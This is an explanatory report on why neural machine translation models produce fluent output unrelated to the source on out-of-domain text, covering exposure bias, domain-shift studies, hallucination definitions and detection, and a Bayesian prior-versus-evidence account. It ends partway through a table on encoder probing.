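# Why neural translation models ignore the source text and fall back on training sentences in unfamiliar domains, and whether exposure bias explains it

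## What are teacher forcing, exposure bias and hallucination in machine translation?

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network to translate text. The network learns from pairs of sentences, a source in one language and a target in another, and a training set holds from a hundred thousand to many millions of these pairs. In the later 2010s, this method replaced statistical machine translation, which assembled translations from stored phrases and had to account for every source word.

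Neural translation models usually produce fluent output, but occasionally it has nothing to do with the source, which researchers call a hallucination. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English model on medical text and then gave it a German line of scripture meaning "So hearken not to those who deny (the Truth)". The model translated it as "Do not drive or use machines." The line was out-of-domain, meaning that it differed in subject and style from the training text, a difference usually called domain shift. Wang and Sennrich suspected exposure bias, a mismatch between the conditions in which a model learns and those in which it translates.

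### Encoder, decoder and cross-attention

The network's encoder turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word. Its decoder produces the target sentence from left to right, one word at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the prefix, which is the translation so far. Early designs compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) instead kept a vector for each source word and had the decoder compute a new weighted average of them for each target word, a method called attention over the source, or cross-attention. The weights depend on how well the decoder's current state matches each source vector, and they sum to one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which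 also uses attention within the encoder and, in the decoder, over the prefix. Most experiments on hallucination use Transformers.

### Training on the correct prefix

Formally, the model is a probability distribution over target sentences y given a source sentence x. It splits the sentence into words y₁, y₂ and so on, and supplies one factor for each:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

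The last "word", yₙ, is an end marker, so the model also has to predict when to stop. The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it is exact. Each factor is the probability of one word given the source and the prefix.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make the human translations in the training data as probable as possible. Hence the name maximum likelihood training, or MLE (the E is for estimation). In practice this means minimising a loss, which for one sentence pair is

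L(θ) = − log p(y₁ | x; θ) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁; θ)

and for the whole training set is the sum over all pairs. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9, that word adds about 0.1 to the loss (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. No term in the sum scores a sentence that the model has written itself.

Each of these terms takes its prefix from the human translation, regardless of what the model would have written. This is called teacher forcing, a term that *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) credits to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. In code, the decoder's input is the target sentence shifted by one place. For the French sentence "Ils regardent .", the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses a start marker followed by the sentence as the decoder's input, and the same sentence followed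 by an end marker as the labels to predict. Because the correct prefixes are all available in advance, a Transformer can train on every position of a sentence at once, with a mask that hides the later words from each position.

A short example from Wang and Sennrich shows how training differs from translating. The source is "Wir haben ihn gefunden." and the reference (the human translation) is "We found him." The pair comes from an out-of-domain test set, but if it were in the training data, the decoder would start with the source and an empty prefix, and the loss at that first step would depend on the probability of "We". If the model gave "Do" a higher probability, the loss would be larger and the parameters would shift a little, but the second step would still use the prefix "We".

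When the model translates, it has no reference to take the prefix from, so each word it picks becomes part of the prefix for the next word. The medical model's output for this sentence was "Do not pass it."

| Step | Prefix under teacher forcing | Word to predict | Prefix while translating | Word the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | We | (empty) | Do |
| 2 | We | found | Do | not |
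| 3 | We found | him | Do not | pass |
| 4 | We found him | . | Do not pass | it |
| 5 | We found him . | (end) | Do not pass it | . |
| 6 | | | Do not pass it . | (end) |

From the second row on, the two prefixes have no word in common.

### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, where the model only continues correct prefixes, and use, where it has to continue its own. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) described the problem in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They warned that an early wrong word can put the network into a state unlike any it reached in training, and that further mistakes then accumulate. They noted that the problem was already familiar in control and reinforcement learning, and pointed to SEARN, an earlier algorithm for tasks made up of a chain of decisions. A few months later, *Sequence Level Training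 with Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), introduced the name "exposure bias" for the mismatch that arises because a model in training sees only words from the data and none of its own predictions.

Scheduled sampling, the remedy of Bengio and colleagues, randomly gives the decoder either the correct previous word or one generated by the model at each training step. The share of correct words starts high and falls during training. Ranzato and colleagues objected that the word to predict still comes from the reference. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", the next word to predict is "walk" again. Their own method gradually moves to training on sentences the model generates, and scores each one as a whole. Minimum risk training, the alternative that Wang and Sennrich tested, also scores whole translations sampled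 from the model.

Exposure bias is different from error propagation, in which an early wrong word makes later words wrong. Exposure bias is a property of the training procedure, so every model trained purely by teacher forcing has it, including models that translate very well. Whether error propagation follows, and how often, is an empirical question. The table also shows that a situation can be unfamiliar even when the prefix is common. "Do not" is presumably a common opening in medical leaflets, but the model had no practice with it as the start of a translation of *this* source.

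### Beam search, BLEU and human judgement

The simplest way to translate is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step but can miss the most probable sentence. For example, if "It" has a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "We" has 0.4, greedy decoding chooses "It". If the most probable word after "It" has a probability of 0.3, the resulting pair has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If "found" follows "We" with a probability of 0.6, "We found" would have been more probable, at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

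At each step, beam search extends every partial translation it has kept by possible next words, then keeps only the k most probable results. The beam size is k, and k = 1 is greedy decoding. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) used a beam of 10 in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, and Wang and Sennrich compared beams of 1, 4 and 50. Keeping several candidates gives some protection against a single bad choice, but Bengio and colleagues noted that the number of candidates is still small compared with the number of possible sentences. Beam search also doesn't remove exposure bias, because the model still generates every prefix in the beam.

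The standard automatic score for a translation is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. It measures what proportion of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and lowers the score if the output is too short. BLEU is nearly useless on a single short sentence. The output "Do not pass it." shares only its full stop with the reference "We found him." Another of Wang and Sennrich's models wrote "We have found it.", which may well be right, because German "ihn" can also refer to a thing. That output shares two words and the full stop with the reference, but no adjacent pair, so plain BLEU is zero for both. Such accidents matter less over a test set of thousands of sentences, but a low score still doesn't show what kind of error caused it.

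Somebody has to read the translations to judge their quality, usually by grading adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning of the source) and fluency (whether it reads as good target language). In Müller and colleagues' evaluation, an annotator graded each on three levels without knowing which system had produced the sentence, and human translations were mixed in as a control. The annotator saw only the translation when grading fluency, so a wrong meaning could not lower that grade. A translation can be fluent and still lose the source's meaning completely. For example, one of their models, again trained on medical text, received the German for "But be subtle about it" and began its translation with the fluent but unrelated "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected".

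### What counts as a hallucination

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "hallucination" to the field in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, which later work usually cites under the name of its co-author Katherine Lee. They used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material", which they provoked by altering the input. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) used a version of this method that adds one common word to the front of a sentence the model translates tolerably, then translates it again. If the new output has almost nothing in common with the old one, it counts as a hallucination under perturbation. They call a severely inadequate translation of an unaltered input a natural hallucination. "Do not drive or use machines" is a natural hallucination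 because the scripture given to the medical model had not been altered.

Raunak and colleagues divide natural hallucinations by their form. Detached hallucinations are fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, a German remark about carrying out checks more rigorously was translated into a passage beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". Oscillatory hallucinations repeat words or phrases. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, give the example "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." They also found that detachment comes in degrees. Their model translated a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm as a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. Because the output kept the city, they call it strongly detached, and they use "fully detached" only for outputs that keep nothing from the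 source.

Hallucination is harder to distinguish from ordinary error. Guerreiro and colleagues exclude omissions, and also wrong names, because a wrong name is still an attempt to translate something in the source. For *HalOmi*, a collection of annotated translations in 18 language directions, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to count a wrong word as hallucinated only if it shared no broad category of meaning with a source word, had no semantic connection to one, and had no reasonable explanation for how a source word could have led to it. One or two such words make a word-level hallucination, while a full hallucination leaves at most a word or two of the sentence intact.

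Studies also differ on whether a hallucination has to be fluent. Müller and colleagues count a translation as a hallucination if it is inadequate and at least partially fluent, and Wang and Sennrich adopt the same rule. Raunak and colleagues include natural hallucinations that are "fluent or otherwise", although their detached type is fluent by definition. Dale and colleagues discarded garbled translations before counting, arguing that a reader can recognise gibberish without knowing the source language, whereas a fluent hallucination misleads.

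Recent papers still define hallucination differently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term from translation into summarisation, where a statement counts as hallucinated if the document doesn't support it, even if it is true. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), on large language models, includes refusals and answers in the wrong language, while *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) prefers the broader term "overgeneration" for what such models add. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on Sinhala–English translation, cites the categories of Guerreiro and colleagues but counts swapped names as strong detachment, an error Guerreiro and colleagues had excluded. Two hallucination rates are therefore comparable only if their definitions match. Unless otherwise stated, this report uses Müller and colleagues' definition, which covers output that is fluent but unrelated to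 the source and so best suits the question of why a model ignores its source.

In all the natural cases, the model had access to the source. The encoder had turned "Wir haben ihn gefunden." into vectors, and the decoder could draw on them at each of its six steps. A human translator who couldn't make out the sentence would presumably leave a gap or translate only the clear words. Müller and colleagues point out that a neural translation model is in effect a language model of the target language conditioned on the source and that, unlike statistical systems, it has no explicit mechanism to ensure that the translation covers every part of the source. This design allows the decoder to ignore the source, but it doesn't explain why the decoder would do so after training on about a million sentence pairs, nearly all of them presumably sound translations.

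## What do translation models do with text from an unfamiliar domain?

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) listed domain mismatch first among the problems neural translation still had to overcome, when Google and other companies were already adopting it. Koehn and Knowles counted text from one source as one domain, and chose five German–English collections: law, medical documents, IT, translations of the Koran, and film subtitles. The smallest, IT, had about 340,000 sentence pairs, and the largest, subtitles, had nearly 14 million.

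They trained one neural system and one statistical system on each collection, then tested every system on all five domains. The neural systems were recurrent networks with attention, the standard design before the Transformer. Each cell below gives the neural BLEU score first, then the statistical one.

| Test text | Trained on law | Trained on medical | Trained on IT | Trained on Koran | Trained on subtitles |
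|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 31.1 / 34.4 | 3.9 / 10.2 | 1.9 / 3.7 | 0.4 / 1.8 | 7.0 / 9.9 |
| Medical | 12.1 / 18.2 | 39.4 / 43.5 | 6.5 / 5.3 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 9.3 / 17.8 |
| IT | 3.5 / 6.9 | 2.0 / 8.5 | 42.1 / 39.8 | 0.0 / 2.3 | 9.2 / 13.6 |
| Koran | 1.3 / 2.2 | 0.6 / 2.0 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 15.9 / 18.8 | 9.0 / 8.4 |
| Subtitles | 2.8 / 6.0 | 1.4 / 5.8 | 3.9 / 4.7 | 1.0 / 5.5 | 25.9 / 22.1 |

When tested on the domain they were trained on, the two methods score about the same, with averages of 30.9 and 31.7. In the other 20 combinations the averages are 3.9 and 6.8, and the neural system scores lower in 17 of them. Both systems in each combination learned from the same sentence pairs and translated the same test text, so the difference between their scores has to come from the method.

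Scores of 4 and 7 both mean that the translations are unusable, and the difference is clearer in the output. One subtitle reads "Schaue um dich herum." ("Look around you."). The neural IT system translated it as "Switches to paused." and the neural medical system produced the reference number and title of an agency's work programme. The Koran system wrote "Take heed of your own souls.", which Koehn and Knowles count as completely unrelated, although it is also a command to pay attention. The statistical medical system wrote "Schaue by dich around.", which any reader can see is a bad translation. Koehn and Knowles worried that the neural output would mislead people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign text. The sentence isn't hard to translate, since the systems trained on subtitles, or on all five collections together, got it right.

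### From medical text to IT, law, scripture and subtitles

Three years later, Müller and colleagues tested whether the problem persisted in Transformer models. They used the same five collections, with new test sets of 2,000 sentence pairs per domain, and trained a neural and a statistical system on only the medical collection, which had about 1.1 million pairs. As a control, they also trained a neural model on all five domains.

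| Test text | Words not seen in medical training | Statistical, medical only | Neural, medical only | Neural, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2.42% | 58.4 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| IT | 20.09% | 21.4 | 17.1 | 44.7 |
| Koran | 18.63% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 15.9 |
| Law | 9.39% | 19.8 | 25.3 | 62.3 |
| Subtitles | 18.16% | 4.7 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Average outside medical | 16.6% | 11.8 | 11.7 | 35.4 |

By this measure, the neural system had caught up with the statistical one. It was three points ahead on medical text. Outside the medical domain the two were level on average, with the neural system well ahead on law and behind in the other three domains. Both still lost about four fifths of their score there. Results were similar for a second language pair, German–Romansh, where the models learned from 100,000 sentence pairs of mostly legal text. On blog posts, the neural model's score fell from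 52.5 to 18.9 and the statistical model's from 45.2 to 15.5.

Unseen words may partly explain the low scores in unfamiliar domains, but they aren't the whole explanation. About one word in forty of the medical test text never occurred in training, against roughly one in five for IT, the Koran and subtitles. (The models split words into smaller pieces, so the encoder still receives input for an unseen word, but the combination of pieces is new.) Law has the fewest unseen words of the four unfamiliar domains and the best score. But IT, which has the most, scores 17.1, while the Koran, with slightly fewer, scores 1.1.

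Another possibility is that the other four test sets are harder to translate. The model trained on all domains averages 35.4 on them, so a network of this type can do far better on the same sentences after training on similar text. (An earlier version of the paper by Müller and colleagues gave 37.5, before they removed overlap between the training and test sets.) This comparison is very convincing for law, where the score rises from 25.3 to 62.3, higher than on medical text. It is less convincing for the Koran and subtitles, where even a model trained on them scores only 15.9 and 18.5, presumably because a verse or a line of dialogue has many acceptable translations and BLEU measures only similarity to the one in the reference. The drop from 61.5 to 11.7 therefore overstates the effect of domain shift. Comparing 35.4 with 11.7, on the same four test sets, is fairer and still shows a loss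 of two thirds.

The statistical system serves as a third control. It learned from the same medical text as the neural model and beat it by 4.3 BLEU points on IT. Müller and colleagues conclude that the trouble lies partly in the neural model's "inductive biases", the assumptions about how to generalise that come with its design. The BLEU scores alone are weak evidence for this, since the neural model won by 5.5 points on law, so the argument depends on what the translations looked like.

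### Fluent and wrong, or clumsy and partly right

The paper's main author graded 100 sentences per domain for adequacy and fluency, using the blind procedure already described. Outside the medical domain, 35% of the neural model's translations were hallucinations, meaning inadequate but at least partly fluent, compared with 4% of the statistical system's. On medical text, the rates were 2% for the neural model and 1% for the statistical system.

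The human translations included as a control also had a hallucination rate of 2%. Some references in these collections are probably very free or belong to a different sentence, and annotators may sometimes make mistakes. Since the neural model's rate on medical text was no higher than the human rate, this evaluation gives no evidence that the model hallucinated there. The 35% rate is based on 400 sentences, so chance could shift it by about five points in either direction, far too little to close the gap.

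The statistical system also translated these texts badly, but it failed in a different way. On the Koran, the annotator found only 2% of its sentences fluent, against 36% of the neural model's. Slides from a 2019 talk by Müller and colleagues on an earlier, recurrent version of the medical model include an example. The source verse says roughly "Then they found no helpers for themselves in place of Allah". The statistical system wrote "Then it for you instead of ALLAH no Beistehende." The neural one wrote "There is no experience in the use of ALLAH." The neural system copied one word, "ALLAH", from the source and put it where a medical document would name a drug.

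Other translations follow the source at first and then depart from it. Müller and colleagues give an example from the law collection, a sentence stating that production in Turkey amounts to 1.3% of Chinese production. The medical Transformer translated it as "the production in slkei is 1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". Drug manufacturers use these cells to make proteins, so "Chinese" must often have preceded "hamster" in the training data. An explanation of hallucination has to cover both translations that are medical from their first words and translations that go wrong after a reasonable start.

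One person did all the grading, so we don't know how often a second annotator would have agreed, and the line between "partially adequate" and "inadequate" is a matter of judgement. The blinding was probably imperfect too, because a half-German sentence is easy to recognise as statistical output. But a lenient or strict annotator would have shifted both systems' figures, which seems unlikely to turn a true tie into 35% against 4%.

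Two other figures from the evaluation are less reliable. Müller and colleagues write that 84% of the neural and 57% of the statistical translations of out-of-domain text were inadequate, whether fluent or not. In the next sentence they use these numbers to explain the extremely low BLEU scores on "these two test sets", without having said which two they mean. They probably mean the Koran and subtitles, which have by far the lowest scores. In the 2019 slides, the inadequate share was 26% for law, 41% for IT and 75% each for the Koran and subtitles, an average of 54%. The later model had better BLEU scores, so its average over the same four domains is unlikely to have risen to 84%, and the 84% probably covers only the two hardest domains. The 35% is clearer, because the paper explicitly labels it as an out-of-domain average.

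### How far away the domain is, and how much data there is

In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) studied a milder change of domain than the extreme case of training only on medical documents and then translating scripture. They built 36 systems, half neural and half statistical, to translate TED talks into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian. They trained some systems only on general text (subtitles and, for some languages, news or United Nations documents), some only on TED talks, and some on both. They scored fluency with a language model and adequacy with a mixture of BLEU and word-vector comparison with the reference, without using human annotators.

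The neural systems consistently produced fluent but inadequate output more often than the statistical ones. The general Chinese system had the highest rate, and it translated a sentence about crows teaching their young as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed ." Its rate was still below 2%, and Martindale and colleagues think their method overcounts such output. Further training on TED talks lowered the rate.

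Part of the difference between 2% and 35% must come from how each was measured. The automatic test flags output about as far from the reference as a randomly chosen sentence, while a human annotator may call a translation inadequate for smaller errors. The situations also differ, since TED talks and subtitles are both mostly spoken language, and most of the general systems were trained on far more text than the medical model, up to 51 million sentence pairs.

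Even without a deliberate change of domain, a neural system trained on too little data can produce fluent text with little connection to the source. Koehn and Knowles trained English–Spanish systems on progressively smaller fractions of a 386-million-word collection. With 1/1,024 of it, under 400,000 words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the statistical one 16.4. The neural system translated a headline about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election as Spanish for "a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". With 1/512 of the collection, the words for "strategy" and "election" appeared, and with 1/64 the translations became respectable.

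Newer systems have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) still lists domain mismatch among the field's open problems. *Salute the Classic* (2024) repeats Koehn and Knowles's cross-domain test with Llama 2, a large language model, after further training on one domain at a time. Llama 2 did better than conventional translation models both inside and outside the training domain, but a version trained on the Koran still fell up to 40 BLEU points short on law. The errors the paper quotes are milder, though, and are mostly unsuitable terms, such as "slide pack" for a foil package, rather than sentences about something else.

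### Hallucinations on clean, familiar text

All the high rates so far come from conditions that make hallucination likely. In 2022 and 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues instead tested a model on text from the same sources as its training data. They trained a Transformer on two thirds of a German–English news translation collection of 5.8 million pairs and kept the rest for testing. After filtering out badly matched pairs, they had about 1.3 million sentences to translate.

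The researchers could not read all 1.3 million translations, so they used ten automatic methods to pick out suspicious ones. From each method, they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and another 250 from the worst 5,000 or so. Professional translators labelled the resulting 3,415 outputs. Although all had been selected as suspicious, 60% were correct. Another 1,073 contained lesser errors, and 294, or 9%, were hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 118 were fully detached from the source, 90 were strongly but not fully detached, and 86 were oscillatory.

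The 9% applies only to a sample of suspected hallucinations, not to all the model's outputs. Dividing 294 by 1.3 million gives a rate of about one in 4,400, but this is a minimum, because the translators saw only a fraction of the outputs that the methods had flagged. The true rate is unknown but clearly far below the medical model's 35%.

Two translators independently labelled 400 of the outputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they reached 0.89 for full detachment, 0.86 for oscillation and only 0.45 for strong detachment. People can agree that a sentence has nothing to do with its source, but they agree much less on how much of the source has to be missing before an error counts as a hallucination, which is a reason to treat any single annotator's count as approximate.

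### Why the usual warning signs failed

Guerreiro and colleagues found that the best sign of a hallucination, when no reference translation is available, was the model's own confidence, measured as the average log-probability per word of its translation. Low scores identified hallucinations about as well as COMET, a neural quality measure that uses the reference. So at least on familiar text, the model tends to assign low probabilities to the words of a hallucination.

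Methods from earlier work did much worse. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) had studied the medical model's out-of-domain translations and counted those with a chrF2 score below 1% as hallucinations. This score measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with the reference. Guerreiro and colleagues applied the rule to all 1.3 million of their translations, and it flagged two.

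The limit is extremely low for two sentences in the same language. One output in the dataset, "The staff were very friendly and helpful.", is fully detached from its source, which is about moving into the rooms and opening the windows to enjoy the view. It still scores several times the limit because the reference contains the word "and" and every letter of the output except f. The medical model's sentence about pharmacokinetic parameters also scores above the limit, even though the reference is "But be subtle about it." The rule can therefore catch only the most extreme cases, such as output with almost no characters in common with the reference, and these are presumably more frequent when a model is far outside its domain. The undercount may not matter much for Müller and Sennrich, who needed the rule only to compare ways of choosing a translation.

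When hallucinations are rare, even an accurate detection rule can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rule catches every hallucination and wrongly flags 1% of all other translations. If 35 in 100 translations are hallucinations, nearly everything it flags is one. If the rate is one in 1,000, it raises about ten false alarms for each real case. The same problem seems to have affected a warning sign based on attention. Several earlier studies had associated hallucination with a decoder that directs most of its attention to the marker at the end of the source, as if it were ignoring the words. In the clean setting, Guerreiro and colleagues found that almost all the translations with this pattern were correct.

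Rules designed to detect one type of hallucination missed most of the other types, and sometimes most of their own. A test for repeated phrases flagged 32 outputs, all of them oscillatory, but missed another 54 oscillatory outputs. A search for outputs that the model had given for several different sources found few hallucinations of any kind. COMET-QE, a version of COMET that works without a reference, detected ordinary errors well but missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations, possibly because such systems are trained on few very bad translations.

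Low probability is only a modest warning sign of hallucination. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, set each detector to catch 90% of the 323 hallucinations they counted in the same dataset, then measured what share of the flagged outputs were hallucinations. The share was 13.9% for sequence probability, not much better than picking outputs at random, and 25.9% for a separate model that compares the meaning of source and translation. Fully detached hallucinations were easier to find, with shares of 31.0% for sequence probability and 70.3% for the separate model. For these, the share was 67.4% for an estimate of how much the source contributed to each predicted word, which requires no outside model.

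The translators' labels describe only the translated text. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a professional can tell that a sentence about hotel staff has nothing to do with its source, but not whether the network was ignoring the source when it generated the sentence.

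## Why can the decoder write a fluent sentence without using the source?

A statistical translation system records which source words it has translated. *Coverage Embedding Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes the record as a vector with one entry per source word. Each entry starts at zero and changes to one when the system translates the word, which it can't then use again. The translation is complete only when no zeros are left. This probably explains why Koehn and Knowles's statistical medical system produced "Schaue by dich around." The system seems to have had no English for two of the German words, and it copied them because it couldn't skip them.

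A standard neural model keeps no such record. It stops when it predicts the end marker, even if much of the source remains untranslated. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) links this to two common faults, omitting some source words and translating others more than once, and adds that neural models tend to favor fluency over adequacy. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) added a version of the record, so that the decoder paid less attention to words it had already translated and more to the rest. The model then dropped and repeated fewer words, so the missing record causes some errors. But neural models without one translate familiar text very well, so something else must change when the text is unfamiliar.

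### The prior and the evidence

A translation model draws on two kinds of information to predict a word. The prefix limits what can come next in a fluent sentence, and the source indicates which of the possible continuations is right. Bayes' rule separates the two:

log p(word | source, prefix) = log p(word | prefix) + log [ p(source | prefix, word) / p(source | prefix) ]

The first term on the right is the prior, the log probability of the word given the prefix but not the source. A model trained on medical text learns its prior from that text. The second term is the evidence from the source. It is positive if adding the word makes the source more likely, negative if it makes the source less likely, and zero if the source doesn't change the word's probability.

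The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the medical model is translating "So hearken not to those who deny (the Truth)" and has written "Do not", which could correctly continue as "Do not listen to those who deny the truth". In medical leaflets, though, "Do not" often comes before "drive" and hardly ever before "listen", so the prior is 0.3 for "drive" and 0.0005 for "listen". The evidence might favour the right word by 5,000 to 1 on familiar text, but by only 20 to 1 on unfamiliar text. Each word's relative weight is its prior multiplied by the evidence.

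| Next word | Prior | Weight at 5,000 to 1 | Share | Weight at 20 to 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| listen | 0.0005 | 2.5 | 89% | 0.01 | 3% |
| drive | 0.3 | 0.3 | 11% | 0.3 | 97% |

The shares compare only these two words. They are equal when the evidence favours "listen" by 600 to 1, which is 0.3 divided by 0.0005. At 20 to 1, the model chooses "drive" because the prior outweighs the source evidence, even though that evidence clearly favours "listen". A reader would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the source.

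Exposure bias plays no part in this example, because the prefix is correct. But the domain both weakens the evidence and determines the prior. A model trained on film subtitles would presumably have a much higher prior for "listen", so evidence of 20 to 1 might be enough.

The split also helps explain two earlier puzzles. The first is why the model doesn't leave a gap, as a human translator who couldn't make out a sentence might. The human translations in the training data presumably contain very few gaps, so a gap has a tiny prior too. The second is why the model in Guerreiro and colleagues' study gave low probabilities to the words of its hallucinations. Among all the words that could follow "Do not", a model with almost no evidence would give "drive" roughly its prior probability of 0.3, whereas strong evidence can raise the right word's probability close to 1.

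A network doesn't compute the two terms separately. Researchers can estimate them by training a language model on target sentences alone and comparing the probabilities that it and the translation model give to the correct words. *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (2020) does this for 40 translation systems and calls the average difference cross-mutual information. By this measure, translating English to Finnish is easier than Finnish to English, even though English to Finnish has a much lower BLEU score. The score is probably lower because Finnish, with its many inflected forms, is itself hard to predict. A low BLEU score therefore doesn't always mean that the source contributed little.

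### How a predictable prefix explains the source away

In the example, the model fails to use the source when it translates. The prefix may also keep it from learning to use the source during training. *The Neural Noisy Channel* (Yu, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) describes a failure in which "highly predictive output prefixes" explain away the input, and the model trains poorly as a result.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the prefix "Do not drive or use" alone gives "machines" a probability of 0.99. The loss for that word is then about 0.01, and even a perfect reading of the source could lower it by no more than that. If the probability were only 0.01, the loss would be 4.6, and the model could remove nearly all of it by learning which German word means "machines". Training therefore rewards the model for using the source only where the prefix leaves the next word uncertain. Medical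 leaflets repeat many standard sentences, so the first few words presumably leave little uncertainty about the rest.

The idea is older than neural translation. Yu and colleagues credit it to Klein and Manning's *Conditional Structure versus Conditional Estimation in NLP Models*, a study of programs that label each word of a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. Some of these programs predict each label from the current word and the previous label. Klein and Manning found that this structure tends to lower accuracy, and their error analysis traced the mistakes partly to how it treats neighbouring labels and words.

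Explaining away is different from exposure bias, although teacher forcing contributes to both. A correct prefix is usually a good clue to the next word, so the model can come to depend on it too much, even if it never has to continue its own mistakes. A training method that changes the prefixes could affect both problems, so an improvement wouldn't by itself show which problem it had reduced.

There is little direct evidence for explaining away in translation. Yu and colleagues' alternative, which also scores how well the translation predicts the source, did better than ordinary models on translation and two other tasks. But they compared the quality of complete systems and didn't measure how much an ordinary model had failed to learn about the source.

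### Breaking a translation with one extra word

Explaining away could weaken a model's use of the source in any domain, so something else must make the evidence from the source so much weaker on unfamiliar text. Müller and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder's representation of an out-of-domain sentence may fall outside the range the decoder was trained on, and that the decoder then seems to ignore it. Testing this would require changing the source and seeing how the translation changes.

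Agarwal and colleagues had made a very small change of this kind in 2018. According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of their work, they used a recurrent German–English model with attention and kept only the test sentences that it translated acceptably. They then inserted a single token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) into the source. They tried common, mid-frequency and rare tokens, placed at the beginning, at the end, just before the end or somewhere in the middle. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it had almost no words in common with the old one.

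Inserting an extra word into the source could provoke hallucinations in 73% of the sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. A very small Transformer was more robust, at about 15%. These figures seem to count every sentence for which at least one of many insertions caused a hallucination, so the risk from any one extra word is presumably much lower.

The network and the rest of the sentence stayed the same, so the added token must have caused the change. It may have weakened the evidence for the whole sentence, or it may have changed one early word, after which the decoder continued from its own wrong prefix. The drop from 73% to 48% suggests that the second explanation accounts for some of the cases, because beam search changes only which partial translations survive, not the model's probabilities. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) also supports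 the second explanation, describing hallucinations that researchers provoked by adding an unknown-word marker to the prefix while leaving the source intact.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried to make their model more robust. Adding an altered copy of every training sentence, which doubled the training set, worked best. The model then hallucinated less, particularly when the inserted tokens were of a type, or in a position, that had appeared in training, as one would expect if unfamiliar input triggers hallucinations. They also tried replacing the network's recurrent cells with a kind that cannot behave chaotically, meaning that small differences cannot grow without limit from one step to the next. Hallucinations became more frequent, so chaos in this sense is unlikely to be the main cause.

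Whole sentences from another domain can have a similar effect to an artificially inserted token. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2021) compares a baseline English–German system with others and, for each pair, counts the sentences on which only one system appears to hallucinate. Such sentences were rare in the training domain but easy to find in IT, legal and medical text. Whether an unfamiliar sentence produces a hallucination therefore depends partly on the details of training. This may be because the prior and the evidence are often nearly balanced on such text, so a small difference between two models can decide the outcome.

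### Does the encoder fail on these sentences?

Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, looked for the part of the network that causes hallucinations. They studied hallucinations on text from other domains rather than those provoked by inserted tokens, which they considered too extreme to be informative.

Researchers trained a Transformer on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, mostly parliamentary proceedings and web text, and then froze its weights. They used news as the familiar test text. For each encoder layer, they trained a small component, called a probe, to predict the words of the reference translation from that layer's vectors. They matched source positions to target positions using the model's cross-attention weights. If a simple probe can predict the right German word from a vector, the vector must contain the information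 needed for that translation.

The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent, first for all 2,000 test sentences in a domain and then for those classed as hallucinated. The embedding is the vector the network looks up for each word piece before the encoder processes any context. Layer 6 is the encoder's last layer.

| Domain | Sentences classed as hallucinated | Embedding: all / hallucinated | Layer 6: all / hallucinated |
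|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 868 | 32.7 / 17.4 | 37.5 / 22.9 |
| Koran | 510 | 18.3 / 13.7 | 21.5 / 15.1 |
| Law | 121 | 36.2 / 14.8 | 40.6 / 18.0 |
| Medical | 355 | 40.1 / 17.2 | 43.7 / 19.0 |
| Subtitles | 679 | 33.3 / 21.4 | 37.6 / 23.3 |

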